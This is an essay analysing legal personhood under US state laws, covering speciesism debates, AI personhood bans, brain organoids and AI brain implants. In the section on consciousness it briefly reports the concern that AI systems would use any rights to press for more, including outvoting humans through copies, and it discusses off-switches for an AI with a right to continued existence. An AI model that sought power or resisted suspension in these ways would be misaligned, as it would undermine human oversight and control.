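If the doctrine is true, it supports both rules, which none of the previous arguments does. But many citizens do not believe it, and Ehrett concedes that the older understanding of natural rights is no longer widely accepted. McMahan also asks when the soul, if that is what sets humans apart, first appeared in evolution, and what happens to it when an embryo splits into twins. A believer could answer that the image of God is a relationship that God established, so biology would not be expected to detect it. That protects the doctrine but weakens its link to taxonomy, because a DNA test would then be only indirect evidence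 of who bears the image.

The law professor Richard Cupp makes a more secular version of Ehrett's argument. He holds that humans are persons because they belong to a community in which the ability to bear legal duties is the norm. This is the nature-of-the-kind argument again, and McMahan's objection applies to it.

### The charge of speciesism

Peter Singer objects that being human is a biological fact with no more moral weight than being white or male. According to *Science and Speciesism*, he defined speciesism in 1975 as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. In a passage quoted in *Speciesism and the idea of equality*, he describes equality as a principle about how to treat people, not a claim that their abilities are equal. This principle requires giving similar interests similar consideration, so an animal's pain counts as much as the same pain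 in a human.

Singer accepts that this position conflicts with the belief that all human lives have equal value. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), he proposes replacing that belief with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals. Hardly any legislature would adopt this view, and anyone who uses his objection against a species test has to say what would protect disabled people instead.

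Shelly Kagan, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, doubts that ordinary people are speciesists. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's report of the lecture version, gives his example of Superman: nobody thinks that belonging to another species makes him matter less. Kagan argues that people instead favour "persons", in the philosopher's sense of self-conscious and at least minimally rational beings. To cover severely disabled humans, he adds "modal persons", who are not persons in that sense but, unlike dogs, could have been if their development had gone differently.

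McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, calls Kagan's modal personism the best defence so far of the moral significance of species, but rejects it. Kagan's category leaves out those who may yet become persons, so an anencephalic infant would seem to outrank a healthy newborn. Adding potential persons fixes this, but the category then includes foetuses and perhaps dogs, if inserting genes could one day raise a dog's intelligence month by month. Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), observes that natural lawyers have long held a similar view and that critics have long disputed it. The main point for legislation is that Kagan's theory would include a nonhuman who thinks as people do, such as Superman, so even a successful version of it would not justify a species-wide ban.

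Bernard Williams defends partiality to humans in "The Human Prejudice", and *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) sets out his reasoning. On this view, things matter to us, not from the point of view of the universe. We value language and reason, presumably in large part because we have them. A philosopher who replaces humanity with those traits therefore has no firmer basis, because they are also just something humans happen to care about. "It's a human being" can then serve as a basic reason that needs no further reason behind it.

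Williams tests this by imagining an invasion by aliens who are wiser than we are and conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thinks it would be reasonable to side with humanity, as people side with a culture under threat, and he suspects that his opponents might have to collaborate with the aliens. Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could treat race as a basic reason in the same way. Grau replies that racists have in practice either discriminated without giving a reason or given false ones, such as claims about intelligence. That is historically true, but it doesn't explain why a racist who openly treated race as a basic reason would be wrong. Williams himself allowed that this difference does not prove that favoring humans is innocent.

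Williams also remarked that animals will never speak up for their own emancipation, so the only question is how we should treat them. This assumption is less safe for AI systems, which can already produce arguments for their own rights. Loyalty to one's own side justifies favouring humans in a conflict, which is much less than denying all other beings legal standing. Grau, who defends Williams, says that a nonhuman animal could in some circumstances have a status equal to or higher than a human's.

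### Consciousness instead of species

The main alternative to species as a test of personhood is consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. Nothing can go well or badly for a being with no experiences, so fundamental rights would have nothing to protect. *Speciesism & Sentientism* defends this test against the charge of prejudice in favour of the conscious by arguing that some nonhumans clearly have interests, whereas no non-conscious thing clearly does. The reply is convincing, but consciousness would be a poor replacement for the rule that every human is a person, because it would exclude anencephalic babies, whom a species test covers. It works better as a test for nonhumans.

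In their November 2026 working paper, the neuroscientist Hoel and Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced technology, argue that natural personhood requires a unified subject that endures over time and whose experiences can be good or bad. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture. Even if frontier systems were conscious, they argue, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because these systems operate as swarms rather than as one lasting individual. They do not dismiss artificial consciousness outright, however, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, considers it inappropriate to rule out AI personhood merely because a system is made of silicon.

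Their case against natural personhood is therefore provisional, since a machine with another architecture might qualify. To prevent this, they recommend building "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that refusing personhood stays morally consistent.

Their case against giving AI the kind of personhood companies have does not depend on consciousness. Hoel argues that rights are freedom from control, and that because AI systems can be copied, a right to vote would soon let them outvote everybody else. He also expects AI systems to use almost any right to press for more. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, dispute the link between rights and loss of control. They argue that under American law, even an AI with a right to continued existence could be subject to a mandatory off-switch, provided that it suspended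 the system reversibly and that someone reviewed the suspension. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Their argument addresses the worry about shutting down a dangerous system but not the worry about copied voters, for which a law denying AI the vote would be enough.

### Whether only living matter can be conscious

A separate argument would permanently exclude computers from personhood. It starts from the premise that personhood requires consciousness and adds that consciousness depends on something living tissue does beyond processing information. On this view, a simulated mind would feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. *The case for neurons* (2024), cited in Hoel's companion paper, *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), presents a "no-go theorem" for consciousness on a chip. Its reasoning is that engineers build chips to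 follow their programs exactly and to suppress any other physical influence, so if consciousness affects what happens in a brain, it could not do the same in a chip.

The premise about living tissue is the weak one. All known conscious beings are alive, but that does not show that life is necessary for consciousness, and nobody has identified a process that consciousness requires and only living matter could carry out. Anyone who thinks that consciousness is a certain kind of computation will also reject the theorem's starting point.

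If the argument is nevertheless right, no conventional computer could be a natural person, however it behaved, and a legislature could say so without injustice. Living matter would be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Dogs and chimpanzees are made of it, so the argument gives no reason to exclude them, and a machine built partly from living neurons might qualify. The argument also doesn't affect companies, whose personhood never depended on consciousness. It therefore supports a substrate test, but a species test would need a separate defence.

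### Banning now or waiting

Ehrett and AI Frontiers reach different conclusions, but neither thinks that today's language models should be legal persons, and both dislike the Ohio bill's declaration that AI is non-sentient. Ehrett objects that the denial makes the idea seem worth taking seriously, since nobody passes a law to say that hammers are not persons. AI Frontiers objects that a legislature cannot settle an open scientific question by voting on it. AI personhood has opponents on the left as well as the right. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) opposes both AI and corporate personhood.

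They disagree about future AI. Ehrett would not base personhood on cognitive capacity at all, so no improvement in the technology could change his answer. AI Frontiers supports narrow bans where the danger is clear, such as on AI voting or marriage between humans and AI, and small trials of limited legal status elsewhere. It warns that broad bans could lock in a mistake.

That fear seems overstated, since these bans are as open to repeal as Utah's, though it may be hard to win enough votes. The more immediate effect, as AI Frontiers acknowledges, is to take the question away from judges. Whether that is a loss depends on who should decide first. The accountability argument favours legislatures, because only they can write the liability rules that any new status would need.

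## Is a brain organoid a human being in law?

A brain organoid is a small three-dimensional culture of human neural tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. It is alive, its DNA is human, and it can respond to electrical signals, but it fails a species test because it is tissue and not a whole organism. The state exclusion lists do not clearly cover it, so it is a borderline case under several of these laws.

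### How organoids grow and what they lack

Most organoids begin with skin, hair or blood cells from a donor. Researchers reprogram these into stem cells that can develop into many cell types, then supply nutrients and growth factors. The cells arrange themselves into structures that resemble parts of the developing brain. Researchers can also start from embryonic stem cells or foetal tissue. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, a British report from May 2026, a typical organoid is about the size of a lentil and contains several million cells, which are genetically identical to the donated tissue.

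An organoid has no blood vessels. Food and oxygen reach it only from the surrounding liquid, so once it is more than a few millimetres across, the cells in the middle die. Even so, *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* (Tangermann, 2026) describes organoids that an international team kept alive in culture for five years. Most organoids resemble the brain of a foetus a few months after conception. They have no sense organs and no body to control unless researchers supply them, for example by fusing several kinds of organoid into an "assembloid" or by transplanting organoids into the brains of rats.

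Neurons in an organoid fire spontaneously, and the pattern changes as the tissue matures. In recordings described in *NeuroSuite for Long‐Term Functional and Structural Studies of Air‐Liquid Interface Cerebral Organoids*, long, reverberating activity on day 82 gave way to short, distinct events by day 110. Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, writes that organoids can show the same patterns of electrical activity as preterm babies. This similarity does not mean that organoids feel anything. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports a broad scientific consensus that current organoids are too simple to be sentient, meaning able to feel things such as pain or pleasure. However, Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, note that under several theories of consciousness, even existing organoids could be conscious. Scientists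 have no agreed test to settle the matter.

### What neural cultures can do

The best-known experiment used a flat layer of neurons instead of an organoid. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that neurons on a silicon chip had learned to play a simple video game. The title of their paper said the neurons "exhibit sentience", and other neuroscientists published a rebuttal the next year.

A University of Tokyo team led by Yoshiho Ikeuchi has since tested learning in actual organoids (Starr, 2026, *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish*). The team placed one, two or three organoids on each electrode-covered chip and left them for more than two weeks, while the grouped organoids grew connections to one another. Then, every day for two weeks, they stimulated two places on each chip 100 times each and recorded the activity elsewhere. On the three-organoid chips, they stimulated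 two of the organoids and recorded from the third. They used a machine-learning program to try to identify from each recording which place they had stimulated.

The researchers had chosen places that produced similar responses, so at first the program was right only about half the time, no better than guessing. With training, it got better at telling the two signals apart in the three-organoid networks, but not in single organoids or pairs. Three-organoid networks that received no stimulation did not show the same change, which suggests that the training, not just the passing of time, caused the improvement. This is evidence of learning, though the task was only to distinguish two signals.

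In another 2026 study, researchers had a robot scan Braille letters, converted each letter into a pattern of electrical stimulation, and delivered it to organoids. Software then identified the letter from the organoids' activity, with an accuracy of about 61% for a single organoid and 83% when the researchers combined data from three. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, reports the higher figure. The journal's announcement, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), adds that scientists are not sure why three organoids did better than one. "Reading" overstates the result, because the percentages measure how well software could decode the organoids' responses. Tissue that merely reacted differently to different inputs would produce a similar score without recognising a letter.

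*Biomimetic Visual Information Spatiotemporal Encoding Method for In Vitro Biological Neural Networks* describes a program that identified images from the responses of cultured neurons. Its accuracy was 71% at first and 80% after more stimulation. On control chips without neurons, it scored about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten patterns. The neurons therefore contributed to the program's accuracy, but the improvement after more stimulation is less certain because accuracy varied by roughly as much as it rose.

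Organoids may also learn from less training than software does. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) describes a prediction task on which organoids needed 4 rounds of training to perform comparably to a conventional program, although the program overtook them after 50. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review of this field, reports goal-directed learning in mouse organoids on a control task. A species test does not depend on ability, so these skills do not affect whether an organoid is a human being under that test. They matter mainly because they make it more likely that someone will ask a court to decide an organoid's legal status.

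### The species test, word by word

The species test that the Tennessee Senate removed, "an individual living member of the species, homo sapiens", is useful for assessing an organoid because almost every word adds a requirement.

The species of a brain organoid is easy to establish. Its cells are human by ancestry because they descend from a human donor's cells, and they also pass a genetic test because the organoid's genome matches the donor's.

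The organoid's cells are also living, but "living" here refers to an organism, so a court would first have to decide whether the organoid is one. That depends on what "member" means.

Only whole organisms are members of a species, and a brain organoid is not a whole organism. It has some of the integration that marks an organism, because its cells take in nutrients, signal to one another and organise themselves, unlike the cells of a kidney on ice. But the organoid's cells do not work together to keep the whole alive, and its centre dies because nothing carries nutrients there.

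Needing a laboratory to survive does not by itself disqualify an organoid from being a human being in law. A premature baby in an incubator also depends on machines, but its heart, lungs and brain already work together. An early embryo has no organs yet but can develop into a body that has them. Kataoka and colleagues point out that an organoid cannot develop into a whole human organism.

The word "individual" is a smaller problem. The three linked organoids in Tokyo could be one individual or three, and researchers have grown "chimeroids", single organoids in which cells from several donors develop. A court would not reach these questions if it had already decided that an organoid is not an organism. Biologists may need a new category, and Lavazza and Reichlin (2023) suggest that organoids can be seen as "novel living entities".

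A substrate-based definition gives the opposite answer. If a statute defined a person as "living human neural tissue", an organoid would qualify, but so would a sliver of brain removed in epilepsy surgery or a flat layer of human neurons on a chip. Requiring a person to be an organism excludes all three.

A species test would exclude an organoid that could think or suffer, however advanced it became. The test would be too narrow if a legislature wanted to protect anything of human origin that can suffer. If the legislature only wanted to identify human beings, the test would have worked correctly, and a separate welfare law could address the suffering.

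### The argument from brain death

Kataoka and colleagues know of only one argument that an organoid could be a human being in law. Andrea Lavazza and Federico Pizzetti base it on the legal criterion of brain death. They reason that if a person ceases to exist when brain activity ends, the presence of brain activity may make something a person, so an organoid with the relevant kind of activity could be a living natural person.

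Lavazza and Pizzetti (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids as a new legal and ethical challenge*, conclude that organoids seem to have no special rights beyond those that apply to human biological material. They add that a sentient organoid could have a claim to moral status, and that the law might then have to adapt.

Even if a person dies when their brain activity stops, it does not follow that anything with brain activity is a person. A person may need brain activity to go on living even though some things that have it are not persons. The law on death applies to someone who is already a person and determines when they stop being one.

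The law singles out the brain because it integrates the body, whereas a patient who loses a kidney or a leg is still the same living person. Lavazza and Pizzetti's supporters could appeal to this special status, but it counts against them because no organoid has a body to integrate. Kataoka and colleagues also report the objection that a natural person must have been born. Birth in law usually means that a foetus has partly or completely left the womb. An organoid is not a foetus and has never been in a womb, so it would not be a natural person under current law, however mentally sophisticated it became.

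### Whether these objections will last

Kataoka and colleagues accept both objections for today's organoids but expect both to weaken. On integration, they point to experiments that give neural tissue something to sense or control. By 2023 researchers had combined brain organoids with eye tissue that responds to light, and with spinal cord tissue and muscle. One team had connected seven types of organoid on a single chip.

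Later work has built longer chains. In *Human Nervous System‐Based Biohybrid Robot‐On‐A‐Chip with Sensing Function for Toxicity Screening*, light on retinal tissue set off signals that travelled through a cerebral organoid to a cluster of motor neurons, the cells that drive muscle. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes a four-part assembloid that models how information about pain and touch reaches the brain. These systems are evidence that researchers can connect the parts so that a signal passes from one end to the other. That is much less than keeping a body alive, and it is not yet evidence that the parts form an organism.

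Kataoka and colleagues also ask how complex the body would need to be. A foetus can generally survive outside the womb from about 22 to 24 weeks, but the Born-Alive Infants Protection Act requires only a single sign of life, such as a breath or a heartbeat, at any stage of development. The brainstem is involved in both breathing and heartbeat, and researchers have already grown brainstem organoids. If controlling a very simple body were enough, an organoid might soon qualify.

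The Act's signs of life determine whether an infant member of the species was born alive, so the Act applies only where there is already an infant. Heart tissue beating in a dish would not satisfy it, even if brainstem tissue controlled the beating.

Their doubts about birth begin with foetal surgery. Surgeons can remove a foetus from the womb before it could survive outside, operate, and put it back. If birth means leaving the womb, the foetus has been born, and the pregnant woman now has a legal person inside her whose interests she must serve as guardian. Artificial wombs will cause similar problems, so lawmakers may have to stop defining birth as leaving the womb. That could remove one obstacle to recognising organoids as legal persons. But the foetus is a developing human organism before, during and after the operation, and a new definition of birth would not make an organoid, which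 is tissue, into such an organism.

The same reply applies to a point Kataoka and colleagues added in 2024. Bioethicists who write about brain death often regard a human body with even minimal consciousness as a living human individual, which could mean that a conscious organoid is one too. But the patients in those discussions already have human bodies, and their consciousness is evidence that they are still alive.

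Suppose researchers joined a brain organoid to other tissues and organs grown from the same donor's cells, until the brain tissue regulated them all. Kataoka and colleagues find it unclear how this would differ from cloning the donor, which many countries prohibit. The result would be alive, descend from human ancestors and function as a whole, so it would seem to pass the species test even though nobody had given birth to it. Current organoids are very far from this. They fail the species test because of what they cannot yet do, but a rule that required birth would exclude them even if they could do it.

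### Juridical personhood

An organoid could also become a juridical person, as companies are, without being classed as a human being. According to Kataoka and colleagues, whether this makes sense depends on why the law treats companies as persons. If a company is only a name for the legal relationships among its stakeholders, the comparison fails, because an organoid is not made up of stakeholders. If a company is a real entity with characteristics of its own, an organoid might qualify once it could feel pleasure or pain. If a juridical person is a legal fiction created for a purpose, almost anything could qualify, provided someone could name the purpose.

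One possible reason to grant an organoid legal personhood is to protect its welfare. Kataoka and colleagues cite a federal court in Ohio that recognised a group of hippopotamuses in Colombia as legal persons, which they see as going beyond ordinary animal welfare law. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because the order only allowed the animals' lawyers to gather testimony for a case in Colombia.

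The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017 because of Māori beliefs about the river and people's responsibilities towards it. Appointed guardians act in its interests. In two interview studies, people tended to see brain organoids as morally distinct, and a legislature could respond by giving organoids guardians who would check that researchers behaved responsibly. An ethics committee could do much of this without organoids becoming legal persons, but a laboratory would find it harder to ignore a guardian who could sue.

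Lavazza and Pizzetti object that personhood for detached human tissue would put a body part on the same legal level as a whole human being, and so reduce human dignity. Kataoka and colleagues reply that companies have even less in common with human beings, yet nobody thinks their personhood insults anyone. That is a good answer as long as the organoid has the same kind of legal status as a company. But Kataoka and colleagues accept that recognising detached tissue as a natural person would reduce human dignity.

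### AI, machine or neither?

A state ban would block juridical personhood only for the things on its list. An organoid on its own does not fit any item on Idaho's list well. It is not a nonhuman animal, and "inanimate object" is an odd description of living tissue, although a court might read the term broadly enough to cover anything that is not a living creature.

An organoid also falls outside Utah's catch-all item on nonhuman members of a taxonomic domain, at least on the natural reading, whether or not a court considers the tissue an organism. If it is not an organism, it belongs to no domain, and if it is one, it belongs to *Homo sapiens* and is a human being. Utah's ban may therefore leave open whether an organoid can be a person, though a court would surely start from the existing rule that such tissue is property. North Dakota's definition has no such gap, because it also lists what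 a person is, and no item there covers an organoid.

Connecting the tissue to a computer adds another difficulty. Cortical Labs sells the CL1, which it calls the world's first biological computer, for about $35,000. The CL1 combines wells of cultured neurons with an interface for stimulating them and analysing their signals. McRae reports on its use with virtual agents and a robot dog. *The Physical Basis of Prediction* (2025) proposes training organoids on a curriculum generated by a language model, which would add conventional AI to the system.

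Tennessee's exclusion of software, hardware and "any type of machine" clearly covers the chip and the program that decodes the signals. Neurons are not hardware or software in the ordinary sense, but a court could call the whole product a machine without classifying the tissue inside it. A lawyer for the tissue alone would reply that being connected to a machine does not make the tissue part of it, just as a patient on a ventilator is not part of the ventilator. The result depends on whether the claimant is the device or the culture, and the law has no rule for deciding that.

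Idaho's law does not define "artificial intelligence", so the argument would be about whether the term covers brain organoids. Neurons that people have grown and trained to perform a task are literally an artificial intelligence, and some scientists use the term "organoid intelligence". But "artificial intelligence" ordinarily refers to computer programs, and nothing suggests that Idaho's legislators had anything else in mind.

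Ohio's bill is the most likely to cover the combination, because it defines AI to include any "system" that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, whatever the system is made of. One could still argue that human neurons perform such functions rather than simulate them. If the bill did apply, it would declare the system non-sentient "for all purposes", and this would include its living human neurons, whose possible sentience is the main reason ethicists worry about organoids.

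International rules on "neurotechnology" are similarly unclear about organoids. UNESCO's 2025 definition covers "devices, systems and procedures" that measure or modulate the nervous system, "encompassing both hardware and software". Stanford Law School's *Are Neural Organoids Part of “Neurotechnology”?* explains that the last phrase could limit the definition to devices and programs or only give examples. If it only gives examples, an organoid might be a "system". The article concludes that the rules probably do not apply to organoids, and recommends that regulators confirm this for now because they wrote the rules with devices in mind. The state exclusion lists would benefit from the same clarification.

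### The rules that apply now

The law currently treats an organoid as property. Kataoka and colleagues explain that it belongs to the researchers or institutions, not to the person who donated the cells. Patent law is largely consistent with this. In the United Kingdom, inventors can patent organoids grown from reprogrammed adult cells, but European case law forbids patents on human embryos. If an organoid counted as a human organism, the American ban on patenting human organisms would apply to it.

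In The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* (2025), the Stanford bioethicist Henry Greely points out that institutional review boards protect human research subjects and separate committees protect laboratory animals, but organoids are neither. "There's no regulatory setup that's looking at the organoids as organoids," he says. American committees do review some related work, such as transplanting organoids into animals. But many federal conditions apply only to publicly funded work, so private companies have more freedom. FinalSpark, a Swiss company that rents out remote access to neural cultures for about $1,000 a month, does not require its customers to disclose what they are doing.

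British law has a similar gap. The Human Tissue Act 2004 excludes material that researchers create outside the body, and the law on embryos no longer applies once they have turned an embryo into a line of stem cells. Guidelines that China issued in April 2025 call for monitoring neural organoids for signs of consciousness by several methods, including recordings of electrical activity, but set no numerical thresholds. An article from the London School of Economics, *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* (2024), raises the possibility that regulation will one day have to protect the interests of the tissue itself.

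On 12 May 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published nine recommendations on neural organoids. It considers legislation premature because organoids are models of the brain and not actual brains, but it wants the government to keep the question under review. It recommends that regulators, funders and scientists agree on guidance identifying possible markers of sentience. Finding such a marker would lead to closer ethical scrutiny but would not automatically stop the research. Universities and companies would also have to log every project that uses neural organoids. All nine concern what people do with organoids or say about them, and none would change an organoid's legal status.

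## Does a brain implant that runs AI change its user's legal status?

A patient with an AI-driven implant is plainly a human being, unlike a brain organoid, which is human tissue outside any human being. Some of what the patient says, does or remembers depends on software, though. On any reasonable reading, none of the American personhood laws takes away that patient's legal personhood. But Ohio's bill could change who pays for the patient's mistakes and who owns what the patient writes. It is still unsettled whether an implant is part of the body.

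### What the implants do

A brain-computer interface records activity in the brain and converts it into commands for a computer or another device. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record of daily use. It describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that has left him paralysed and made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model turns those estimates into the most likely words.

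Over 19 months he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He produced about 183,000 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. When researchers gave him set sentences to say, the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. In everyday use, he rated 53% of his sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 13% himself and called 26% mostly correct, which leaves about 8% wrong. The study has only one participant, and the AI runs outside his body, on computers on a cart connected by wires through his skin.

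Other devices put more of the hardware in the body. In September 2026 Paradromics (2026) announced that a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease had talked to her grandchildren by phone through a fully implanted interface. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active trials for controlling devices and for decoding speech. In March 2026 China approved NEO, an implant that helps people with paralysed hands. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) describes it as the first invasive interface that any country has approved for routine clinical use.

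Deep brain stimulation works in the other direction, sending current into the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. Older stimulators deliver a constant current, while adaptive ones adjust it in response to brain activity. According to the review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, the largest home trial enrolled 68 people, tested two adaptive modes in 30 of them and followed 40 for about ten months. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, a study of eight patients, average well-being improved and six chose to stay on the adaptive setting, though all eight knew which setting they were on. These commercial devices mostly just change the current when a particular brain rhythm crosses a threshold. A newer approach uses decoders that recognise what the patient is doing. *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves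 gait in Parkinson’s disease* describes one such system, developed from recordings of 35 people and tested in four.

Memory prostheses are much less advanced. In a healthy hippocampus, the brain structure that forms new memories, signals pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. The prosthesis records CA3, uses a mathematical model of that patient's cells to predict what CA1 should do, and stimulates CA1 accordingly. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury who tried this did about 35% better on a memory task. A simpler method, steady stimulation of a nerve bundle called the fornix, missed its main goal in a trial of 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* argues that a true prosthesis, which nobody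 has built, would have to replace the output of the hippocampus, not only route signals around the damage.

### Could an implant user marry in Ohio?

Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from being spouses. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, support a ban on marrying chatbots but object that the bill defines AI so broadly that it could include a memory implant or a bionic limb that learns from nerve signals. They ask whether a patient with such an implant or a veteran with such a limb could still legally marry, though they accept that the drafters did not intend to prevent such marriages.

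The objection succeeds only if the implant counts as AI, having the implant makes the patient partly AI, and being partly AI makes the patient an "AI system" under the bill.

The implant would often count as AI under the Ohio General Assembly's definition, which covers any system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produces outputs by computation. Alexander and Simon quote only the first condition, but the second excludes very little. A memory prosthesis imitates a cognitive function, and a speech decoder infers which words its user means. A limb that learns its user's signals is a less clear case. A stimulator that follows a threshold rule probably falls outside the definition, since adjusting a current that way does not much resemble human cognition.

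A legal category that applies to part of a person does not automatically apply to the whole person. Someone whose brain implant runs AI is partly AI in the loose sense that someone with a titanium hip is partly titanium. A pacemaker is a medical device, but the rules on selling and testing medical devices have never applied to the patients who have one, even though many of them would die without it.

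The objection fails at its last step. The bill bars an AI system from a union "with a human or another AI system", so it treats humans and AI systems as separate categories. It also defines an AI system's owner to include a natural person who operates one. The patient is therefore a human who owns or uses an AI system, and the patient is the one marrying. An Ohio judge would also have a constitutional reason to read the bill this way, because the U.S. Supreme Court treats marriage as a fundamental right.

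The bill's wording leaves a little room to argue that a patient with an AI implant is an AI system. The bill defines "AI" but not "AI system", and "any system" could literally describe a patient and an implant working together. Its definition of "person" excludes AI systems without an exception for human beings. On that reading the patient would lose much more than the right to marry, which is a good reason for a court to reject it. A sentence stating that nobody becomes an AI system by using or containing one would rule out this reading. Alexander and Simon would instead ban only contracts and ceremonies that claim to create a marriage with a text-based language model, and would have the legislature review the law periodically. Their version protects implant users but would not cover a companion that works by voice or video.

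The bill's other clauses would affect implant users more than the marriage clause. If the man with ALS wrote a novel through his decoder, he could claim it as the system's operator, but so could the decoder's developer, because the bill's rule on AI output covers both. The bill also makes owners and users liable for harm even when they use the system as intended. Someone who forgets to turn off a stove is normally liable only if they were careless, but a person who forgot because their memory prosthesis failed might be liable without any fault. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the sponsor wants to end "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence. That aim makes sense for a company that relies on a chatbot, but it is harsh on a patient whose memory runs on the device.

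Ohio probably won't have to deal with these issues soon. Trau (2026) reported in November that the legislature was unlikely to pass AI rules before its December deadline.

### One patient under three laws

Suppose a woman can no longer form memories and an AI prosthesis forms them for her. Over the years, surgeons replace more of her brain with similar devices, until 5, then 50, then 95 per cent of its function is artificial. These figures are far beyond current technology; the man with ALS has 256 electrodes in a brain of roughly 86 billion neurons. "Per cent of function" is also a vague measure, because the cerebellum holds about four-fifths of those neurons, yet a few people have lived without one. No statute mentions a percentage, so a court would have to decide what to measure before it could decide how much artificial function would change her legal status.

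At 5 per cent, the bus driver's legal status is unchanged under all three texts. In Utah she is a living organism with human parents, so she is a human being and falls outside the state's catch-all ban on personhood for nonhuman organisms. In Tennessee her prosthesis is a machine, but she is not. In Ohio she is a human who operates an AI system. Courts in all three states could not recognise the prosthesis itself as a person, but that would not affect her status.

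At 50 per cent, she is still a person under Utah and Tennessee law, because in ordinary speech someone with a half-artificial brain is not a machine. Ohio's rules on property and liability would start to fail, because they depend on somebody separate from the AI system having "directed or employed" it. If half of her thinking runs on the device, nobody can tell which half of a decision directed the other, or which part of a letter the device generated. She would still be liable as both owner and user, but Ohio's bill would not settle who owned the letter.

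The Tennessee law is also unclear at 95 per cent, because it excludes "any type of machine" without defining the term. By weight she is almost entirely flesh, since a brain makes up only about 2% of the body. If the test is which part makes the decisions, she is mostly a machine, and a relative who wanted to overturn her will might argue that. A judge could reply that the sponsors were worried about AI chief executives and candidates, not people like her. The species test that the Senate deleted would have helped her more, because she is still a living member of *Homo sapiens*.

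Utah kept its species test only in the last item on its list, so the test would not protect her if a court decided she had become an artificial intelligence. A court would almost certainly find that she had not, because she was born rather than made, but it would have to supply that reason itself. Ohio's text would leave her worse off, because she would look like both "a human" and an "AI system".

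She would still be legally alive. American states generally recognise brain death only when every function of the entire brain has irreversibly stopped, and 5 per cent of her brain still functions. Replacing the whole brain with software raises further problems, because none of the living brain would remain.

### The argument from gradual replacement

Philosophers have used cases like the bus driver's to argue that personhood does not depend on biology. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of her neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. She is surely still a person, and replacing a second neuron, then a third, seems to make no more difference than replacing the first. She is therefore still a person when every neuron has been replaced, so personhood does not require living neurons.

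Put that way, the argument is flawed. Similar reasoning would show that nobody goes bald, because losing one hair never makes the difference. Many small changes can add up to a large one even if no single change is decisive.

The philosopher David Chalmers has a stronger version of the thought experiment, which asks what would happen to her consciousness as chips replaced her neurons one by one. If it vanished at a particular neuron, replacing that single cell would have ended her consciousness. If it faded gradually, she would at some point be barely conscious while still insisting, sincerely and fluently, that everything felt normal. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that her consciousness would stay the same. People who think that consciousness needs living tissue reject the setup because they doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Current implants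 do not settle the matter, because a device that improves scores on one memory task is far from a perfect copy of the hippocampus.

A defender of a biological definition does not have to win that dispute. Animalism, a view Eric Olson has defended at length, holds that each of us is a human organism. The bus driver has a heart, a liver and an immune system, she has human parents, and her body keeps itself going. Replacing her neurons changes part of that organism, as a kidney transplant does. So she remains a human being throughout, and a species test gives the right answer at 95 per cent however well the chips work.

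This reply is persuasive when the user still has a living body. It also matches how the law treats people whose minds change drastically. A man with advanced dementia may have lost most of his memories and much of his character, but he is still married and still owns his house. However, the reply gives no weight to the mind. If the devices worked perfectly and her body then died, she would be dead under a species test even if the devices went on talking in her voice. Anyone who finds that wrong has a real objection to the species test, though it only applies once the body is dead.

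*Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a 2017 review, cites a claim that becoming more robotic makes a person less human, as well as the opposing view that people have always extended themselves with tools. Whatever the first claim's merits in ethics, nobody is more or less human than anyone else under a species test for legal personhood.

### Is the implant part of the body?

A patient is a person whether the implant is part of them or something they own, but the distinction matters when someone damages the device or wants it back. Quigley and Ayihongbe (2018) examine this distinction in *Everyday Cyborgs* under English law, which divides the world into persons and things. A pacemaker is a thing before surgery. They found that no court had decided whether it remains a thing once implanted, becomes part of the patient, or acquires some mixed status.

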